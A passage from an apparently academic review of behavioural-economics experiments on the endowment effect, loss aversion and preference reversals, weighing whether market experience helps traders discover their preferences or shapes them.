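Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, studied far more people. When an Indian company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), regulations require it to set aside about a third of the shares for small investors. The company also sets a minimum purchase. If small investors ask for more shares than are available, dividing the shares in proportion to their requests could leave each person with less than the minimum. For example, if the minimum is 100 shares and an applicant's proportional allotment is 25, a lottery gives 100 shares to one in four such applicants, and the rest get their money back.

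Because chance picks the winners, winners and losers should have the same opinion of the company on average. Once the shares are on the market, anyone can buy or sell them at the same price. If ownership makes no difference, about the same proportion of each group should soon hold the stock. Among 1.5 million investors, however, 62.4 percent of winners held it at the end of the month after it began trading, compared with 1 percent of losers. After six months, the figures were 46.6 and 1.6 percent, and even after two years winners were 35 percentage points more likely to hold it. A gap this large is especially surprising because people mostly buy shares to make money, not to enjoy owning them.

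#### Testing for trading costs

To trade a stock, investors have to pay commissions and taxes, log in to an account, and, if they are selling, remember that they own it. These obstacles could produce a gap between winners and losers even if ownership has no effect on how people value the shares. Let *v* be what a share is worth to an investor, *P* its market price and *c* the full cost of a trade in money terms. A winner keeps her shares if *v* is more than *P* − *c*, the amount she would get by selling. A loser buys only if *v* is more than *P* + *c*. An investor whose *v* falls between those two amounts will hold the stock if she won it and do without it if she lost. More investors fall in this range when *c* is larger.

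If costs explain the gap, it should nearly disappear among people who find trading cheap and easy. Anagol and colleagues found that even among the most active 1 percent of investors, who had made more than 30 trades a month before the lottery, winners were about 30 percentage points more likely than losers to hold the stock. A gap also remained among investors who often made other trades as small as their IPO holding, so the sums were not too small to bother with. It remained, too, among people who had sold the shares they won in an earlier lottery and so clearly knew they could sell such shares.

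Purchases are the hardest to account for with this explanation. Winners were more likely to buy additional shares of the same stock than losers were to buy any, although both had to pay to trade. Losers didn't compensate by buying similar stocks. Winning draws people's attention to a company, and in related work Anagol and colleagues found that winners also traded their other stocks more and moved money into the same industry. Attention could therefore explain some of the extra purchases, but it is a much less convincing explanation for why someone who trades every day would keep the shares she won.

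The issue price of the shares may explain part of the gap. Losers often had to pay more on the market than the winners had paid, and they may have resented it. If so, the gap should disappear for stocks that trade close to their issue price. On the first day, losers who traded actively bought almost no shares at any price. By the end of the first full month, they had bought more of the stocks trading close to their issue price, but a gap remained.

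#### What changes with experience

Anagol and colleagues measured experience by the number of IPOs in which an investor had received shares over the previous ten years. The gap between winners and losers shrank as this number rose, which agrees with List, but it never closed. At the end of the first month, among investors with more than 30 earlier allotments, winners still held 27 percent of the shares they had won, while losers held the equivalent of 7 percent. This difference of 20 percentage points is about a third of the difference in the full sample.

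The lottery randomly assigned shares, not experience, so the decline with experience is a correlation, like List's first results. Anagol and colleagues controlled for many differences between investors and between offerings, but people who like to sell quickly for a profit may still be the ones who keep applying. The evidence for the remaining 20-point gap is stronger, because chance separated experienced winners from experienced losers. Thirty rounds of practice with real money and a published market price seem to meet Plott's conditions for most decisions, but they did not produce the result he predicted.

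### Other anomalies among people with experience

The same sportscard dealers who had nearly overcome the endowment effect were still prone to another anomaly. List (2002), in *Preference Reversals of a Different Kind*, compared bids for a set of ten good cards with bids for the same ten plus three inferior ones. The larger set contains everything in the smaller one, so it can't be worth less. People who saw the two sets together bid more for the larger set, but among people who saw only one set, including professional dealers, those who saw the larger set bid less. The usual explanation is that someone judging a set by itself goes by the quality of a typical card, which the three inferior cards lower.

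This result is stronger evidence that preferences are constructed than the swap rates are, because a settled dislike of giving things up can't explain it. Dealers know the cards and the market as well as anyone. Yet a dealer who values a set of thirteen cards below a set of ten when he sees only one of them, and would reverse that order if he saw both, is working out his valuation from whatever is in front of him.

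Professional traders were more prone than students to a different anomaly, myopic loss aversion, in an experiment reported in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?* (Haigh and List, 2005). People with this tendency take fewer risks when they check their investments often, because they see more losses. The experiment had nine rounds. In each round, participants received 100 units of money and could bet any part of it, with a 1 in 3 chance of winning 2.5 times the bet and a 2 in 3 chance of losing it. Some people bet one round at a time and saw each result. Others had to place the same bet on three rounds at once and saw only the combined result.

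To a person with a loss aversion coefficient of λ, a single bet of one unit is attractive if

(1/3)(2.5) − (2/3)λ > 0, or λ < 1.25.

For three bets together, the possible results are a gain of 7.5, a gain of 4, a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 3, with probabilities of 1/27, 6/27, 12/27 and 8/27. The three bets are attractive if

(7.5 + 6 × 4 + 12 × 0.5 − 8 × 3λ) / 27 > 0, or λ < 1.56.

A person with a λ of 1.4 would turn down each bet separately but accept all three as a package, because the package loses money only 30 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a single bet. Someone with a λ of 2, the usual estimate, should refuse the package too, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

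Haigh and List expected 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade to be less affected by how results were shown than 64 students at the University of Maryland. The students bet about 51 units when they saw every result and 62.5 when they saw the combined results, while the traders bet 45 and 75. Combining the results therefore raised bets by 30 units among the traders and by less than 12 among the students. The traders played for four times as much money per unit, so higher stakes don't seem to have reduced the effect. *Myopic Loss Aversion* reports the same effect among professional traders in a later field experiment.

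Haigh and List suggest that people may think differently about risky and riskless choices, and that experience helps only with riskless ones. The Indian lotteries cast doubt on this as a general rule, because shares are risky and the more experienced investors had a smaller endowment effect. It is also unclear what the Chicago traders had learned, since they had chosen their profession and may always have been more sensitive to running losses than other people.

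A more recent study also linked experience to a stronger bias. For *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?*, Emami Namini and Kapoor (2025) interviewed 107 restaurant owners and managers in the Netherlands, in an industry where many businesses fail, and asked them questions with stakes of €200,000. The median loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.6, which is not unusual, but the mean was 10.1 because some owners put an enormous weight on losses. People with more experience in the business had a higher λ. It was not correlated with anything else they measured, including age, firm size and willingness to take risks.

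Repeated losses may have made these owners more cautious, or cautious owners may run safer restaurants and last longer. But people who fear failure may also leave the business early, in which case the correlation would understate the effect of experience. The finding also concerns loss aversion, which may not predict the endowment effect. In the German household survey, people's loss aversion was unrelated to whether they swapped their towel or notebook, so owners who have become more averse to losses might still trade goods readily.

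Emami Namini and Kapoor also estimated λ from staffing decisions at two large restaurants in Canada, where managers decide during the evening when to stop giving new customers to each waiter. They compared the profit a manager could expect that night with the profit on the same day a week earlier, and estimated how much more the manager responded to a shortfall than to a gain. The estimate was 4.2 overall and 9.5 on slow days with few managers present, but loss aversion disappeared on busy days. These figures depend on a statistical model of what managers expected. If they are roughly right, experienced managers' attitude to losses varies from night to night.

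### People with almost no market experience

*Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues, 2014) found that among Hadza hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, the endowment effect was stronger in camps with more exposure to markets. If practice in markets removes the effect, it should have been weaker there. Some Hadza camps are near the village of Mangola, where tourists come to watch hunts and buy bows and arrows, and where the Hadza buy food and other goods. Other camps are so remote that finding them can take days. Apicella and colleagues gave 91 adults one exchange test with two kinds of biscuits and another with two lighters. People swapped 53 percent of the time in the remote camps and 25 percent of the time in the camps near the village.

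Selection is a less likely explanation here than at a card show, because nearly everyone who was attached to possessions would have had to move close to Mangola to produce this difference. Apicella and colleagues checked an earlier survey of Hadza social ties and found that only 3.8 percent of the ties among the camps they compared crossed the lake, which suggests that few people had moved from one side to the other. Familiarity with the goods doesn't explain the difference, since the stands in Mangola sold neither those biscuits nor those lighters. The way the experimenter handed over the items doesn't explain it either, since the difference remained when she tossed a coin in front of people to decide which item was theirs and didn't let them hold either one until they had chosen.

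The study does not establish that markets cause the endowment effect, because the Hadza near Mangola had encountered paid work, new goods and visitors with different ideas about property as well as buying and selling. It included only eight camps, so a few local differences could have affected the results. Hadza customs may also explain why people in the remote camps cared so little about which item was theirs. The Hadza share nearly all their food, and someone with two knives can expect another person to demand the spare.

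The remote Hadza are as rational as List's dealers by the standard of the exchange test, even though they had not had the practice that Plott thinks people need. But some of them may have had no preference between two similar packets of biscuits. A person who doesn't care which she gets and decides on a whim will swap half of the time, which is also the rate that theory predicts for a group of people with firm preferences. Some of the dealers may have been indifferent too, so their 45 percent swap rate shows only that holding a ticket stub had little influence on them. List would have had to offer each dealer the same choice more than once to learn whether they had a settled preference between the stub and the certificate.

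## What experienced traders have learned

List's trading experiment suggests that practice makes people more willing to swap, but we can't tell from a swap rate what they have learned. A dealer who readily trades away a ticket stub may know his own tastes better than a beginner does. He may also have found that swaps rarely go wrong, stopped expecting to keep things, or come to care less about losing them. Plott's hypothesis predicts that experience helps people discover which item they prefer, but the dealer could have learned any of these last three things without doing so.

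### Doubts about the goods and doubts about trading

Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguish two kinds of doubt that could make a person keep what she has. Choice uncertainty is doubt about which good she prefers. Trade uncertainty is doubt about the act of trading, such as worry about a hidden cost or about offending an experimenter by giving back what looks like a present.

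Even slight doubts about swapping can matter in an exchange test, because experimenters choose goods of about equal value. Let *d* be how many dollars more a person values the other good than her own, and let *k* be the dollar value she puts on avoiding the trouble or risk she fears from a swap. She swaps if *d* is greater than *k*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is spread evenly across people from −$1 to $1. If *k* is zero, half of them swap. If *k* is 36 cents, only the 32 percent with a *d* above 36 cents swap. A worry worth 36 cents would hardly affect the sale of a car, but here it stops more than a third of the people who would otherwise swap.

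List leaned towards choice uncertainty, suggesting in 2004 that experienced people trade more because they are surer of their preferences or of what the goods are worth. This is plausible for sports memorabilia, since each piece is different and regular traders have more practice at judging them. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports a laboratory experiment that also suggests that uncertainty about value matters. The gap between WTA and WTP generally grew as people became less certain what an item was worth. However, the experimenters had assigned the values, so participants were unsure of a number rather than their own tastes.

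List found that people who made eleven or more card trades a month were also more willing to swap mugs and chocolate bars. They may have learned that swapping is safe, a lesson they could apply to anything. Choice uncertainty is a poor explanation for the finding.

#### Forcing people to trade

Engelmann and Hollard (2009), in *A Shock Therapy Against the “Endowment Effect”*, report an experiment with 74 students in Martinique, most of them studying economics. It began with three rounds of trading, each lasting up to five minutes. In each round, every student received one of two goods at random and could bargain with anyone in the room. The goods were coffee and rice, then crisps and cola, then a notepad and a pen. In two of the four sessions, students kept whatever they had at the end of a round. In the other two, students who ended a round with the same kind of good they started with had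 to give it back and got nothing for that round.

The students then filled in a survey and received either a rewritable DVD or a pack of copy paper as payment. Each student went alone into another room, where an experimenter offered to exchange the student's item for the other one.

| Trading rounds | Swapped paper for DVD | Swapped DVD for paper | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 25% (5 of 20) | 38.9% (7 of 18) | 31.9% |
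| Forced trade | 55% (11 of 20) | 37.5% (6 of 16) | 46.3% |

The endowment effect persisted after free trade but almost disappeared after forced trade. Forced trade made students trade when they would rather not have. It gave them no extra chance to learn which of the two goods they liked, because both groups had seen the same goods for the same time and the DVDs and paper were new to everyone. Engelmann and Hollard conclude that traders discover their preferences about trading itself, such as how much they mind its risks.

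This would also explain why people learn so slowly in a free market. The person in the example could find out that a swap costs less than she fears only by swapping when she stood to gain less than 36 cents, and she avoids those swaps. She is like Alice, who never tastes the quince, except that she would still make swaps that promised a large gain and could learn from those that nothing bad happens. Engelmann and Hollard suggest that someone who badly wants the other good doesn't pay attention to the risk and so learns nothing about it. In the free-trade sessions, three of the ten students who had traded at least twice swapped at the end, as did three of the ten who had never traded. That fits the suggestion, though groups of ten are too small to show much. Engelmann and Hollard also point out that most people buy things every day but hardly ever sell anything.

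The experiment is small, and the table shows that the difference between the conditions came entirely from students who started with paper. Those who started with a DVD swapped at about the same rate in both conditions. Each figure also comes from a single session, in which the students had just spent three rounds bargaining with one another, so one persuasive trader could have influenced many of them. The difference between the conditions narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). Students may also have concluded from the forced rounds that the experimenters wanted them to trade. Engelmann and Hollard accept this possibility, but reply that a wish to please the experimenter is unrelated to which good a student prefers, so it would also be a reason to doubt that the swap rate measures tastes.

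List saw a similar change only after months of trading, and he wonders whether laboratory experiments exaggerate how much people learn. Participants in an experiment concentrate on the one thing the experimenter has changed, while a visitor to a card show has many other things to notice. Trade uncertainty can't be the full explanation, because in the Indian share lotteries a large gap remained even among investors who traded more than 30 times a month.

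### Misunderstanding the procedure

A person can also keep a good, or ask too much for it, because she misunderstands what the experimenter is asking. This is a particular risk with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, which researchers use to encourage people to state their prices honestly. An owner states the lowest price she would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the good.

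Suppose a mug is worth $5 to her. If she asks for $7 and the draw is $6, she keeps a mug she would gladly have sold for $6. If she asks for $3 and the draw is $4, she has to sell the mug for less than it's worth to her. So she does best by asking for $5. But someone used to haggling may start high when she sells and low when she buys, and her two prices will then differ even if she isn't attached to the mug.

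Plott and Kathryn Zeiler tested this explanation in an experiment published in 2005. They trained people in the mechanism and gave them paid practice before asking about mugs, and the gap between WTA and WTP disappeared. In separate exchange experiments, published in 2007, they varied how people received a good, whether the experimenter hinted at its value, where it lay when people chose, and whether others could see them choose. These details strongly affected how many people swapped. For example, if an experimenter picks out a mug for a student, the student may take the choice as a recommendation.

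If Plott and Zeiler are right, many beginners only appear to be attached to what they own. Dealers may do better because they recognize an offer to trade as an ordinary offer. That would be institutional learning, and it would be little evidence of how well dealers know their tastes.

#### The dispute over lotteries

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated Plott and Zeiler's experiment and also found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs. But they found a significant and persistent gap when people used the same procedure to price lotteries. Plott and Zeiler's unpublished lottery data showed the same gap. A procedure that clears up misunderstandings about pricing should work for both mugs and lotteries, so these results seriously challenged the idea that misunderstandings cause the gap.

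Plott and Zeiler replied in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (2010) that they had used the lotteries only as practice. Participants priced fourteen of them, including four that paid a small sum for certain, to learn how the mechanism worked before pricing the mugs. Plott and Zeiler did not consider the lottery rounds a fair test because participants had no practice before them. They conceded that two sentences in the abstract of their 2005 paper might mislead if read in isolation, and that it should have called the lotteries training tools.

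Plott and Zeiler also argued that the lottery answers were full of mistakes. Many people had stated prices that made no sense for the lottery they were given. Buyers and sellers also seemed to hold different beliefs about their chances of winning. If so, they weren't pricing the same thing, and a gap between their prices doesn't show whether ownership affected them. In their published reply, *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the “Endowment Effect,” Subject Misconceptions* (2011), they associated the lottery gaps with unstable attitudes towards uncertainty.

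They are right that practice rounds make poor evidence. Still, if pricing fourteen lotteries taught people enough to price a mug, it would probably have helped with the later lotteries too. The gap persisted, which suggests that it didn't help enough. A better defense is that lotteries are a special case. Engelmann and Hollard point out that practice may remove a person's doubts about trading, but a lottery is still a gamble however often she trades. This might also help explain why experienced investors in India held on to shares, whose future price nobody knows.

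Another possible reason the mug gap disappeared is that the paid lotteries raised buyers' offers for the mugs, since people who have just won money sometimes spend it more freely. Plott and Zeiler reply that Isoni and colleagues' data can't properly test this idea, and that it conflicts with the pattern of results in other experiments.

Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, tried to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings for mugs and failed. Since one replication for mugs has succeeded and one has failed, the safest conclusion is that misunderstanding accounts for some of the gap in some experiments. Confusion about a pricing mechanism can't explain List's exchange tests, where nobody had to name a price, but the social misunderstandings that Plott and Zeiler describe could still have affected beginners there.

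### What owners expect to happen

Dealers may dislike losses as much as anyone but not think of a sale as a loss. In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that people judge gains and losses against what they expected to have, rather than what they own. A shopkeeper who sells a pair of shoes has lost nothing by this standard, because she never expected to keep them. If card dealers view their possessions the same way, they can swap freely without becoming less loss-averse.

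Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner for its use alone. In the theory, an unexpected gain gives her extra satisfaction equal to its value, while an unexpected loss subtracts λ times its value.

If she expects to keep the mug, keeping it is worth 5 to her. Selling it at a price *p* brings her *p*, plus another *p* because the money is an unexpected gain, minus 5λ because she has unexpectedly lost the mug. She sells if

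2*p* − 5λ > 5, or *p* > 5(1 + λ)/2.

If she expects to sell, a sale brings her *p* and no surprises. Keeping the mug would be worth 5, plus 5 for the unexpected gain of a mug, minus λ*p* for the money she had counted on. She sells if

*p* > 10 − λ*p*, or *p* > 10/(1 + λ).

With a λ of 2, her lowest price is $7.50 if she expects to keep the mug and about $3.33 if she expects to sell it. At any price between the two, she will do whatever she expected to do. Her liking for mugs and her aversion to losses are the same in both cases, so a fall in her price from $7.50 to $3.33 would not mean she had discovered anything about her tastes. It is also hard to say which price is the true one.

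This account would help explain why the Chicago traders were still so sensitive to how often they saw their losses, since years of trading need not have lowered their λ. It could also explain the forced-trade experiment. After three rounds of having to give up everything they started with, the students may have expected to part with whatever they received next.

The idea that people are reluctant to give up what they expect to keep fits List's card show less well, because nearly everyone there said they planned to keep their item. A dealer who expected to take his ticket stub home should have been reluctant to trade it. Perhaps dealers at a show think they might trade away anything they are holding, but it is easy to attribute expectations to people after seeing what they did. For a stronger test, an experimenter has to change what people expect.

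#### An experiment that changed expectations

Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, ran such a test with 1,024 people at the University of Bonn. Their starting point was that earlier experiments had assumed everyone is loss-averse, when some people may be gain-seeking, giving more weight to a gain than to an equal loss.

Researchers randomly gave each person one of two objects, then asked how much she liked and wanted each one and which she would choose. They estimated her loss aversion, λ, from how strongly she favored the object she had been given, after adjusting for its popularity. On all three questions, 38 percent of people favored their own object, while 26 percent favored the other one. An estimated 76 percent of people had a λ above 1, which means they were loss-averse, and 24 percent had a λ below 1.

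In the second stage, people received one of two new objects and decided whether to swap it for the other. Some took an ordinary exchange test. The others knew there was a 50 percent chance that the experimenters would make them swap whatever they chose. A person in this group who chose to keep her object couldn't be sure which one she would end up with, and if she was loss-averse, she would feel the absence of the one she didn't get. Agreeing to swap made the outcome certain. Expectations should therefore make loss-averse people more willing to swap in this group than in the ordinary test, and gain-seeking people less willing.

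On average, the risk of a forced exchange made no difference, and about 38 percent of people swapped in both groups. But the risk had opposite effects on people with high and low λ. According to a line that Campos-Mercade and colleagues fitted to the results, it raised the chance of swapping from 23 to 44 percent for a person with a λ of 2.5. For a person with a λ of 0.5, the chance fell from 51 to 28 percent.

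The second stage used different items from the first, so a taste for particular items would not have predicted these results. People who had seen the thermos and the picnic mat in the first stage saw a USB stick and a set of pens in the second, and vice versa. Without this swap, the first stage might have measured people's tastes and not their attitudes to loss, since someone who liked her thermos better than the mat might just like thermoses.

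The results don't match the theory exactly. The effect should change direction at a λ of 1, but it did so at about 1.5, so some mildly loss-averse people responded in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Differences in λ also explained only a small part of the variation in who swapped. Campos-Mercade and colleagues think that attention, the starting point and limits on people's reasoning may matter as well. Their experiment shows that expectations can change how willing people are to swap, but they didn't study experienced traders, so it doesn't show that expectations explain the dealers' behaviour.

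Differences in λ between people also complicate the usual interpretation of a swap rate. A group that swaps half the time might combine loss-averse people who prefer to keep what they have with gain-seeking people who want something new. Gain-seekers may also be more likely to become traders.

However, it isn't clear that people can be sorted so neatly. A second experiment measured how much work 500 students would do for different rates of pay, and again about a quarter seemed gain-seeking. The students also chose between lotteries, and the λ that Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated from those choices correlated only weakly (0.09) with the λ from the students' work decisions. Someone who dislikes losing money on a bet may therefore not be especially reluctant to give up a baseball card.

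### Less distress at selling

Experienced traders may also find it less unpleasant to sell. Asai, Ertac and colleagues (2016), in *Trading experience modulates anterior insula to reduce the endowment effect*, compared brain activity in experienced and inexperienced traders. When they sold things, the experienced traders had less activity in the right anterior insula, a region that researchers often associate with unpleasant feelings. The two groups did not differ in the nucleus accumbens or the orbitofrontal cortex, which researchers more often associate with reward and value. Differences in insula activity statistically accounted for at least part of the link between experience and a smaller endowment effect. The results were similar for beginners whom the researchers paid to gain trading experience, which makes it less likely that the results arose because calm people had chosen to become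 traders.

Asai and colleagues conclude that frequent trading probably weakens the endowment effect by reducing people's negative reactions to selling. If so, trading changes how people feel about giving up goods more than how they value them. But the insula is also active in many other situations, including when people face risk. A trader who no longer worries about being cheated, or who expected to sell all along, might show the same drop in activity. So the brain scans fit trade uncertainty and the theory of Kőszegi and Rabin about as well as they fit a general loss of distress.

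Price data support the same conclusion as the scans. Experience changes sellers' prices much more than buyers' prices, which would have no obvious explanation if traders had mainly learned how much they liked ticket stubs. List thinks that beginners overestimate how much it will hurt to give something up, and he cites laboratory work by Deborah Kermer and colleagues with similar results. On this view, beginners ask high prices because they expect to miss what they sell, and they correct that forecast after selling a few things and finding that they don't miss them.

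If a beginner learned by trading that selling upset her less than she expected, that would be a kind of discovery and would support Plott. But she would have discovered how she feels about selling, not whether she prefers one good to another. The same prices may also have a different explanation: the beginner is right that selling would upset her, and dealers have become hardened to it. A nurse who no longer feels faint at the sight of blood was not mistaken about feeling faint as a student. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could ask beginners how much they expect to mind a sale and then, some days later, how much they did mind.

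The answer matters for List's proposed correction to survey prices, which puts the true value 15% of the way from WTP to WTA. For the beginner who would pay $5 and accept $25, that is $8. If she has overestimated how upset she would be, she will be content with $8 once she has sold the stub, but otherwise she would need the full $25 to make up for the loss.

List had larger sums in mind, such as the damages owed after an oil spill. For the duck hunters, who offered $247 and asked for $1,044, the formula would value the lost habitat at about $367 each, roughly a third of what they asked for. That figure would be based on how card traders came to value ticket stubs, but the hunters have never sold a wetland and could not buy this one back if they missed it. List says economists would need much more research before adopting such a correction.

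## Whether repeated markets correct preferences or shape them

Nobody recorded the prices that List's card dealers saw during their years of trading, so it is hard to tell what they learned from them. Laboratory auctions compress trading into about an hour, and the experimenter knows every price each person has seen. Many of the best-known anomalies fade in these auctions over repeated rounds. Economists disagree about whether this is because people discover what they want or because they copy the prices they see.

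### How a repeated auction works

In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) used a median-price selling auction, which goes as follows:

1. Each trader receives a lottery ticket, for example one that pays either £2 or £9.
2. She goes through a list of prices and says whether she would sell the ticket at each one. The highest price she refuses is her ask.
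3. The computer ranks all the asks and announces the middle one as the market price.
4. Traders who asked for less than the market price sell at that price, and the others keep their tickets. Everyone learns the price and whether she has sold.
5. The next round begins with the same traders and the same tickets.

When the session ends, the computer picks one round at random and pays people according to its outcome. A trader does best by refusing only the prices that are too low for her. She can't gain by exaggerating, because if her ask becomes the market price, she doesn't sell. A buying auction works the same way, with bids in place of asks.

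### Three reasons an anomaly can fade

Suppose owners ask far more than buyers bid in the first round of an auction, but the two prices are close by the sixth. Plott would expect this, because practice and feedback help people correct their mistakes. But an auction doesn't reveal everyone's mistakes. Loomes and colleagues argue that it works through market discipline, which means that people correct the errors that have left them worse off.

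A trader who asks £6 for a ticket worth £4 to her is worse off for asking too much only when the market price falls between the two. At £5, for example, she keeps a ticket she would rather have sold, which gives her a reason to ask for less next time. At £7, she sells for £7, just as she would have done with an ask of £4, and at £3 she rightly keeps the ticket.

Market discipline therefore acts mainly on marginal traders, whose valuations are close to the market price. Loomes and colleagues show that this discipline stops once nobody regrets having sold or not sold. By then the price is about what it would have been if everyone had answered correctly, but traders whose valuations are far from it may still be giving wrong answers. So an anomaly could disappear from market prices while many individuals still showed it.

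The third possibility is shaping, in which people move their valuations towards the prices they have seen, whatever they valued before. Tufano writes a simple version as

b_t = b_{t−1} + θ(p_{t−1} − b_{t−1})

Here b_t is a person's bid or ask in round *t*, p_{t−1} is the market price in the previous round, and θ is the share of the gap between them that she closes each round. The table shows what happens to two invented groups of five sellers if θ is one half. The groups start out the same, except that one seller in the second group asks for £8 instead of £3.

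| Round | Asks in the first group | Price | Asks in the second group | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2, £3, £4, £7, £9 | £4 | £2, £4, £7, £8, £9 | £7 |
| 2 | £3, £3.50, £4, £5.50, £6.50 | £4 | £4.50, £5.50, £7, £7.50, £8 | £7 |
| 6 | £3.94, £3.97, £4, £4.09, £4.16 | £4 | £6.84, £6.91, £7, £7.03, £7.06 | £7 |

By round six, the asks in each group are within 22 pence of one another and hardly change from round to round. But a seller who began at £2 ends up at £3.94 in the first group and £6.84 in the second, because of what one stranger asked for in the first round. Someone who watched only one group might mistake this convergence for five confused people working out what a ticket was worth.

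#### When the auction rule closes the gap

Shaping can also make the gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay disappear. Suppose people bid £2 for a mug on average, while owners ask for £5. The price is the second-highest bid in a second-price buying auction and the second-lowest ask in a second-price selling auction, and both might be £3.50. If people move towards the price they see, buyers will bid more and owners will ask for less, so the gap will close even if nobody has learned anything about how much they value the mug.

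Knetsch, Tang and Thaler compared the second-price rule in 2001 with one that should have the opposite effect. In groups of ten, they set the price by the ninth-highest bid or the ninth-lowest ask, so buyers saw a low price and sellers a high one. Under the second-price rule, bids for mugs rose over the rounds and asks fell. Under the ninth-price rule, bids fell and asks rose. If people had been discovering how much they liked mugs, their valuations should have moved in the same direction under both rules. Several of the studies in which the gap shrank had used second-price auctions, so the rule may partly explain their results.

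A median price avoids this bias because it comes from the middle of the bids and asks. *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) found that the gap still shrank in median-price auctions, but that people's valuations of lotteries also moved towards earlier prices. In an experiment by List and Jason Shogren, however, past prices had only a small effect on bids for sandwiches that might carry harmful bacteria, and no effect when bidders knew more about the sandwiches.

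### The gap closes but the reversals remain

In their later experiment, Loomes and colleagues looked at two anomalies in the same people. They divided 175 students into 33 groups, which traded two bets in six-round median-price auctions. The $ bet offered a 19 percent chance of £18, and the P bet offered an 81 percent chance of £4. Each student both bought and sold each bet, and chose between the two at the end.

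| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average gap between asks and bids** | | |
| $ bet, all students | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| $ bet, median traders | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| P bet, all students | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| P bet, median traders | £0.38 | £0.15 |
| **Students whose choices and prices disagreed** | | |
| Chose P, asked more for $ | 49 | 42 |
| Chose $, asked more for P | 10 | 19 |
| Chose P, bid more for $ | 39 | 41 |
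| Chose $, bid more for P | 10 | 12 |

The median traders are the people whose bids or asks set the price. By round six, the gap between their asks and bids was too small to distinguish from zero, while the gap among all students had shrunk but was still clear. Market discipline predicts both results. Shaping doesn't explain the median traders' result well, because it doesn't move the median ask, as the prices in the invented groups show, so their result is good evidence that practice corrected something.

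Repeated trading may only have corrected a habit of haggling. The median traders' asks for the $ bet fell from £5.40 to £3.83, while their bids hardly moved, from £3.75 to £3.64. Loomes and colleagues suggest that sellers stopped overstating their prices once they understood the auction, which would be institutional learning. They also suggest that people who repeatedly plan to sell may stop thinking of a sale as a loss.

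Preference reversals were much more persistent. Among sellers, the usual kind, in which people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, became somewhat less common. But the opposite kind became more common, so the total rose from 59 to 61. Buyers hardly changed. Market discipline doesn't seem to have helped most where it should have, among people who asked for close to the market price. In the last round, 58 students made asks within 50 pence of the price for both bets. Of these, 17 made the usual reversal and 5 the opposite one.

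The auction gave students little reason to notice these inconsistencies. They learned the market price and whether they had traded, but not whether their price for the $ bet agreed with what they would choose. If most people in a group overprice the $ bet, the market price will also be too high, and nobody's price will look odd. Even in round six, median traders priced the $ bet above its average payoff of £3.42, although people choosing between a bet and a certain sum usually avoid risk, and many would accept a sum smaller than the bet's average payoff.

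The students chose between the bets only once, so more practice at choosing might have changed the results. Loomes and colleagues doubt that it would have helped, because other experiments have found that people's choices grow more cautious with repetition. More cautious students would choose the P bet more often and, if prices stayed the same, show more of the usual reversals. A better objection is that nobody played a bet until the session was over, so the students had feedback about the market but no experience of owning a $ bet and losing.

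### Which feedback corrects an answer

In an experiment that James Cox and David Grether published in 1996, people did see their bets played as they went along. Plott uses it as an example of preference discovery, and Braga reviews it in detail. Groups of five took part in five rounds of second-price selling auctions for each bet, then chose between the bets. Among people who chose the P bet, the share who had asked more for the $ bet fell from 75 percent in the first round to 28 percent in the fifth. Among those who chose the $ bet, the share who had asked more for the P bet rose from 8 to 33 percent. The remaining inconsistencies were therefore no longer clearly more common in one direction, and could have been random mistakes.

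Another group named selling prices five times without an auction, using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The usual reversals became less common in this group too, falling from 73 to 40 percent, but there were no opposite reversals in the fifth round. Cox and Grether inferred that people learn something from a market that they don't learn from repetition and feedback alone. However, the fifth-round figures for this group come from only 20 choices, and it isn't obvious what else people would learn from a market.

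Prices and losses are two other possible explanations. Cox and Grether found that people's asks followed the last market price, which was low because it was the second-lowest ask. Asks for $ bets vary more than asks for P bets, so a low price would pull $ asks down further and remove many of the usual reversals. People also had many chances to lose, because four of the five traders in an auction kept their bet each round and played it, and $ bets usually lose. The amount they could lose did not affect their first ask but did affect later ones.

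Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, ran two experiments to see whether people followed prices or reacted to bad outcomes. They found little evidence of people following prices, and strong evidence that people lowered their valuations after doing badly. Limited market experience eliminated the usual preference reversal, but the opposite reversal appeared with more experience.

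This is difficult to reconcile with the discovered preference hypothesis. If practice leads people to a consistent preference, more practice should not take them past it. An experimenter who had stopped when preferences became consistent would have reported that the market made people rational. People also learned little about the bet from losing, since they already knew the odds. The $ bet in the Las Vegas casino loses five times in six, and someone who has just lost on it several times has the same chance of winning as before. She may have learned that she hates losing, which would count as discovering a preference, but then she should become less willing to choose the bet as well as less willing to pay for it.

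#### Making people pay for inconsistency

Money pumps give much sharper feedback than auctions because people lose money directly from a reversal. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu published an experiment in 1990 in which 83 people said which of two bets they preferred and gave a fair price for each. When people preferred one bet but priced the other higher, the experimenters put them through a losing cycle of trades and asked again about the same pair, repeating this until the answers agreed. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they needed 1.7 cycles on average to become consistent. Only 16 of the 83 initially reversed on the second pair, and 7 on the third.

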